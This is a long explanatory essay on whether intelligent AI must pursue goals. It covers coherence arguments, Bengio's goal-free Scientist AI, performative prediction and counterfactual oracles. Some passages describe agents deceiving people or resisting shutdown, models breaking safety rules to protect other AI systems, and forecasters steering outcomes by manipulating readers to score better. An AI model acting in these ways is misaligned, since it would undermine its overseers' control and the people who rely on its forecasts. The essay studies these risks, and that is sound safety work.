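Another argument that intelligence implies goals doesn't depend on how a system solves problems. It relies on coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose choices are inconsistent in certain ways will suffer avoidable losses. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, describes such an agent as following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

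Suppose a delivery company's program pays 500 dollars to save an hour on one delivery but refuses to pay 100 dollars to save an hour on each of five others. If it did the reverse, it would save five hours for the same 500 dollars. To avoid every loss of this kind, it has to trade time against money at a consistent rate. When outcomes are uncertain, the same reasoning leads to the rule of choosing the action a with the highest expected utility:

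EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) U(o)

Here p(o|a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Elliott Thornley and Dan H dispute even this step in *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

Some people go further and argue that a superintelligent machine would avoid such losses, would therefore maximise expected utility, and so would pursue goals. Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a robot that only twitches would maximise expected utility if it valued that exact series of twitches. So we can't infer from expected utility theory that an intelligent machine will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

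The same freedom makes it hard to say what counts as a loss. In an example from AI Impacts, an airline boasts that it got a customer to pay for a series of flights that took her back to where she started. She wasted her money if she cared only about where she ended up, but she may have wanted the trip.

A result about language models gives a practical version of Shah's point. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a way to improve a base model's answers without any reward, by favouring whole solutions that the model already gives a high probability. If one solution is twice as likely as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely. The paper reports that this matched reward training with one attempt per problem, though Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain on AIME problems. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*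 (2026) proves that exactly the same behaviour is optimal for a certain reward, based on the probability the original model gives to each solution. So we can describe one system either as sampling from its predictions or as maximising a reward, and we can't tell from the mathematics which description explains its behaviour.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a weaker conclusion. In the discussion that followed, Grace distinguished weakly having goals, which means sometimes taking certain outcomes into account, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. An agent that weakly has goals loses something by its own standards whenever it is inconsistent, so it has a reason to become more consistent. The delivery program, for example, already values time and money and would get more of both by correcting its choices.

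Shah largely agreed with Grace about agents that already care about something. He had meant to question the earlier step from being intelligent to caring about anything. He thought a superintelligent machine probably would care about things, but that this depended on how people built it and did not follow from principles of rationality. Grace agreed that the pressure toward consistency probably doesn't affect a system with no goals. A weather program that gives a 70 percent chance of rain and a 40 percent chance of no rain is inconsistent too, but correcting the error will improve its forecasts without making it prefer one kind of weather to another.

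Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Grace's post. He compared utility to the health points that video game characters lose when they are injured. Someone could prove that more health points are always better in a certain kind of game, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, replied that if similar arguments gave doctors a reliable way to decide whom to treat first, that would be a great advance, even if nobody had fully defined "damage". Ngo accepted that such a measure could help with those decisions, but he objected to using it to understand or design the inside of a mind. He thought researchers needed to study concepts, instincts and desires for that.

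Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also leaves the question open. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might have the final goal of curing diseases or counting grains of sand. But the thesis doesn't imply that an intelligent machine must have a final goal, or that it can lack one, so people can accept it whether or not they think intelligence requires goals.

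### A matter of degree

Ngo thinks it is more useful to ask how goal-directed a system is, and in what ways. He lists six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. They make it easier to see what a program that searches only for proofs would lack:

| Trait | What it involves | A program that searches only for proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | None |
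| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | Strong, but only for steps in a proof |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | Strong, but the only outcome is a proof |
| Scale | Taking account of distant and long-term effects | None outside the proof |
| Coherence | Working as a whole toward the plan it judges best | Strong |
| Flexibility | Changing the plan when circumstances change | Strong, within the proof |

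A program working on a theorem can plan very well while taking no account of itself or the world. A person working on the same theorem would have all six traits, so we could easily confuse the two if we ask only whether each has a goal.

Ngo expects more intelligent systems to acquire these traits more easily, but he thinks the traits have to develop in training and won't appear unless training selects for them. He could imagine a language model that had none of these traits but answered questions no human could. He compares such a model to the human visual system, which does a great deal of useful processing without being very goal-directed itself.

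He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Training in an open-ended environment favours systems that consider the long-term effects of their actions, and competition with other systems favours those that can change their plans. Companies will also have a reason to build such systems, because a machine that can work out how to complete a broad task is more useful than one that has to wait for the next question.

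## Can a capable AI be built without goals in the world?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI systems, thinks engineers can build something like the model Ngo imagined, which answers questions no human could but pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Bengio and his colleagues fear that very capable agents will pursue their goals by deceiving people or resisting being switched off, so they want a machine that understands the world without trying to change it.

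### Theories and probabilities

Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system doesn't have to choose one theory, because it can average over them:

P(y|x,D) = Σ P(T|x,D) P(y|x,T)

- y is the statement whose probability someone wants to know.
- x is whatever the question takes for granted.
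- D is the data.
- P(T|x,D) is the probability that theory T is true, given x and the data.
- P(y|x,T) is how probable y would be if T were true.

Suppose 20 percent of new drugs of a certain type work, and the maker of one announces that it works. Makers of working drugs always announce this, but makers of useless ones also do so 75 percent of the time, so the announcement raises the probability that the drug works only to 25 percent. Then an independent trial finds a benefit. Trials find a benefit for 80 percent of working drugs and 5 percent of useless ones, so the probability rises to 84 percent. If someone asks whether a second trial will also find a benefit, the system averages over the two theories, that the drug works and that it doesn't, and answers 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.05, or about 68 percent.

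Scientist AI would average over theories in much the same way that Solomonoff induction averages over programs. There are far too many theories to list, so it would have to approximate the average with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power should make the system safer as well as more accurate, since its training has a single best solution and more computing brings the network closer to that solution.

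A language model trained on a drug maker's press releases would learn to write that the drug works. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by rewriting the training data. The system would learn from records such as "the maker stated in 2025 that the drug works", which is true whether or not the drug works. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would appear as plain facts. During training, the system would also estimate the probability that the drug works, as one possible explanation for the maker's statement.

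The same rewriting should stop the system from picking up human goals. If a character in a story begs not to die, the system's task is to explain the plea rather than continue it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems.

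Hard questions still require a search for useful ideas. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might help, such as the outline of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Within a problem, the Explainer therefore has something like the aim of finding statements that improve the prediction.

Finally, the designers want the system to have no preference about the effects of its answers. Training can penalise it for giving the wrong probability, but developers must not reward it, or choose one version over another, because of what happened after people read its answers. They can record those events and include them in the data for a later system, as they would any other events. The predictor could still estimate what effects an answer would have without preferring any of them.

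Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). Each is a matter of degree, and they want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

### How far has the work got?

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and a research team of more than a dozen. Bengio said the first step was to demonstrate the method, so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train a system as large as the leading ones.

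LawZero's main result so far is the theoretical argument in the 2026 paper. In use, a guardrail would withhold any answer that the predictor expected to raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it would raise the risk of that harm above a chosen limit even behind the guardrail. They then give an upper bound on the probability that training produces one:

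probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by the size of their errors. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000.

The bound follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues think C is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. They think R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in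 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration. Errors often have a common cause. A predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 turns, and the share of such predictors could be close to 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Tests could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that it is small.

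The paper reports no experiments, and it describes what rewriting the data must achieve but not how to do it. In an experiment listed by LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models during one sentence and asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. This is relevant to whether a model could notice that it was in training, but it doesn't show that a predictor without goals can be highly capable. When NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, LawZero (2026) still described training and evaluating the core components at scale as future work.

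The plan describes in detail how someone might separate intelligence from goals, but nobody has yet shown that the result would match a leading AI system.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even a predictor with no goals can affect the world, because people act on forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank this month. If the published figure is below 20 percent, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 2 percent. If it is 20 percent or more, enough of them worry to raise the chance to 70 percent. Forecasts of 2 percent and 70 percent would therefore both be calibrated, meaning that runs would happen as often as the forecaster says.

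But the two forecasts don't score equally well. Using natural logarithms, the expected penalties are:

0.02 × ln(1/0.02) + 0.98 × ln(1/0.98) ≈ 0.10

0.70 × ln(1/0.70) + 0.30 × ln(1/0.30) ≈ 0.61

In bits, as before, these are 0.14 and 0.88, so the calm bank is easier to predict. If developers score forecasters after publication and keep the one with the lowest penalty, they will favour one that keeps the bank calm, even if they care only about accuracy.

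The result is welcome in this case, but the score rewards predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good. Suppose forecasting a 99.9 percent chance of a run would cause such panic that a run followed 99.9 percent of the time. The expected penalty for that forecast would be only about 0.008, so the same developers would favour a forecaster that ruins the bank.

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and his colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" for forecasting that changes what it forecasts. They call a forecast stable if it is the best one for the world that results from publishing it, and optimal if no other forecast would score better once we count each forecast's effects. In the original example, forecasts of 2 percent and 70 percent are both stable, but only 2 percent is optimal.

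The training method affects which self-fulfilling forecast of a bank run a forecaster settles on. If developers only correct each forecast to match what happened, a forecaster that starts at 30 percent will move to 70 percent and stay there, because runs follow its forecast 70 percent of the time. One that starts at 10 percent will move to 2 percent. Neither gains anything by steering depositors. Developers do reward steering if they choose between the two forecasters by how well they score in use, and the rules for training Scientist AI forbid choosing that way.

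The rules don't determine which forecast to publish, however. Bengio and colleagues require a published probability q to satisfy this condition, where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" means that someone publishes q, whatever the predictor would otherwise have said:

q = Q(run | do(publish q))

Since 2 percent and 70 percent both satisfy it, something has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to separate software with written rules that people can check, such as preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm. The guardrail would also block the higher forecast, because if the chance of a run is 2 percent when nobody publishes anything, publishing 70 percent multiplies the odds of a run by about 114.

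The complete system then does have an aim in the world, to avoid certain harms, but people have written it down and can change it. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, but depositors used to a monthly figure might panic if it didn't appear.

Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once people have read it. Suppose a road jams 90 percent of the time if the published chance of a jam is below 50 percent, but only 20 percent of the time if the published chance is 50 percent or higher, because drivers then stay away. The paper suggests publishing the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 50 percent, although the true chance would then be 20 percent.

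Another example in the paper shows that calibration alone gives very little protection. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and if a forecaster publishes a chance between 25 and 75 percent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance. The forecaster could therefore push the marker toward almost any position while staying calibrated. The paper's formal condition requires a predictor to treat futures alike if they were equally likely initially. For this marker, any pull toward a point five steps to the right must come with an equal pull toward the point five steps to the left. This rules out steering to a chosen spot on one side but, as the authors concede, not steering to the middle.

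### Scoring answers that nobody reads

As a simpler precaution, the 2025 plan suggested having Scientist AI predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* calls it philosophically difficult to make an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a way to train for such answers, which he described with Xavier O'Rorke in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. Each time it answers, a random device decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people read the answer and the oracle receives no score. Occasionally the device hides the answer, and a program later scores it against what happened. Armstrong called this a counterfactual oracle because it learns to say what would happen if nobody read its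 answer.

In the bank example, the chance of a run in a month when nobody reads the oracle's answer is 2 percent, whatever that answer is. Answering 2 percent brings an expected penalty of 0.10. Answering 99.9 percent, which scored well when it could frighten people, now brings an expected penalty of about 6.8. The oracle can't improve its score by manipulating readers, because only unread answers are scored.

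The remedy has drawbacks. If an oracle predicts that a flood will drown 100 people, officials may clear the area and nobody will drown. The forecast was useful, but the officials also needed to know how many people would be in danger after a warning, and the oracle isn't trained to predict that. It also learns slowly. If the device hides one answer in 100, the oracle must make 50,000 forecasts to get 500 scores, and people must do without those 500 answers, which they might need.

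People may read an oracle's forecast one month and not the next. If training rewards the oracle for its total score over many months, it could raise that score by using the forecasts people read to make later months more predictable. Developers therefore have to score each answer separately, without crediting it for the scores of later answers.

Armstrong assumes that an oracle may aim for a high score, and proposes removing its incentive to raise that score by influencing people. Bengio and colleagues hope instead to train a system that never develops preferences. The scoring rule alone cannot guarantee either result, because a system may learn something other than what its training rewards.

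### Many services with narrow jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another alternative to a single machine that pursues goals across the world. He described a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, limited resources and limited time. A service can have a goal, but only until its task is finished. In a hospital, one service might read scans, another might suggest treatments and a third might arrange appointments. Another service could help engineers build new ones, so that the collection could eventually do anything people wanted done.

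Companies do sell services of this kind. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* describes a product that researches legal questions and writes the answers. The product is a general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with added instructions and a larger index of legal sources. On 120 legal assignments, it met every requirement 20.8 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for the general model alone. Specialising a service can therefore improve it, as Drexler would expect. But this service is limited by how OpenAI has set it up, since the underlying model can do many other things.

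Limiting each service also doesn't guarantee that the combined system is limited. If the treatment service always acts on the scans and the appointment service always acts on the treatments, the hospital has a system that pursues patients' recovery over months, although no single service does. Whether that is a problem depends on who can stop it. Bengio and colleagues similarly leave open whether their safety argument for Scientist AI holds when several predictors interact.

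### Do tools turn into agents?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only inform people will lose out to systems that act. In Branwen's view, agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person to read advice and carry it out. Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose its own data, computations and experiments.

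Suppose a system has 390 minutes of computing time for 100 problems. Ninety of them take one minute each, and ten take 30 minutes each. If it spends the same time on every problem, each gets 3.9 minutes and the system solves 90. If it can stop when it finishes a problem and spend the time it saves on the hard ones, it solves all 100. Choosing which data to collect can help as much, for example when someone looks for the right setting of a dial by turning it instead of reading records of random settings.

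Much of what companies have built since then fits Gwern's argument. Leading models now choose how long to reason and which tools to use. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether a system benefits from choosing its own data. Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had found for itself, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of computer tasks that was not part of the training. This is the company's own result on one benchmark, and OpenAI had newer models by then.

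Gwern was also largely right about where companies would invest. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Google were spending heavily on agents to create virtual employees. By January 2026, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents because they promised quick profits and lower costs.

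But most of the actions Gwern lists don't require a goal in the world. A system that decides which legal case to read next needs to know what would improve its answer, but it doesn't need to care whether the client wins. Bengio and colleagues would let their system search databases and run programs if this made its answer to the current question more accurate. They would treat the results as evidence and judge a search by the accuracy of the prediction.

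The Scientist AI proposal rules out training the predictor on the consequences of its own actions, since that could teach it to steer events. This may be a serious handicap. If some abilities come only from long practice at taking actions, Scientist AI will have to learn them from records of others who practised, or do without them. Nobody has measured how much ability it would lose.

Companies' purchases are also weak evidence about what kinds of AI can be built. A business that wants a program fixed will pay more for a system that fixes it than for one that estimates which fault is causing the problem. Predictors still do well where people mainly want information. Biologists widely use Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but doesn't act on its predictions.

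### The predictor and its user

Another objection is that a useful predictor is always part of something that has goals. Suppose a company manager asks Scientist AI how likely each of 500 plans is to double the company's sales, and carries out the plan with the highest probability. Together, the manager and the predictor choose actions for their expected outcomes, as an agent does. A short program could replace the manager, and the company would have a reason to use one because it would save time and money.

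This is a large concession to those who connect intelligence with action. A prediction changes nothing until someone uses it, and much of its value comes from helping people get what they want. The predictor and manager together can also be dangerous, even if the predictor is honest. Suppose the predictor assesses 500 dangerous plans and has a 1 percent chance of wrongly rating each one safe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is then about 99 percent, and a manager who looks only for plans that pass may well choose it. If the plans are too complicated for the manager to understand, approval becomes a formality, and it is doubtful whether the pair is still pursuing the manager's goals.

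But the objection doesn't show that the predictor has goals. A doctor trying to save a patient and a poisoner trying to kill one could ask the predictor what a given dose would do and get the same answer. If the predictor had a goal about the patient, it would have a reason to mislead one of them. The same predictor can serve opposite goals, which suggests that most of a system's intelligence can be in one part and its goal in another.

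It also means a predictor without goals won't protect anyone from the poisoner. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument. Bengio told Fortune, as Infobae reported, that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands.
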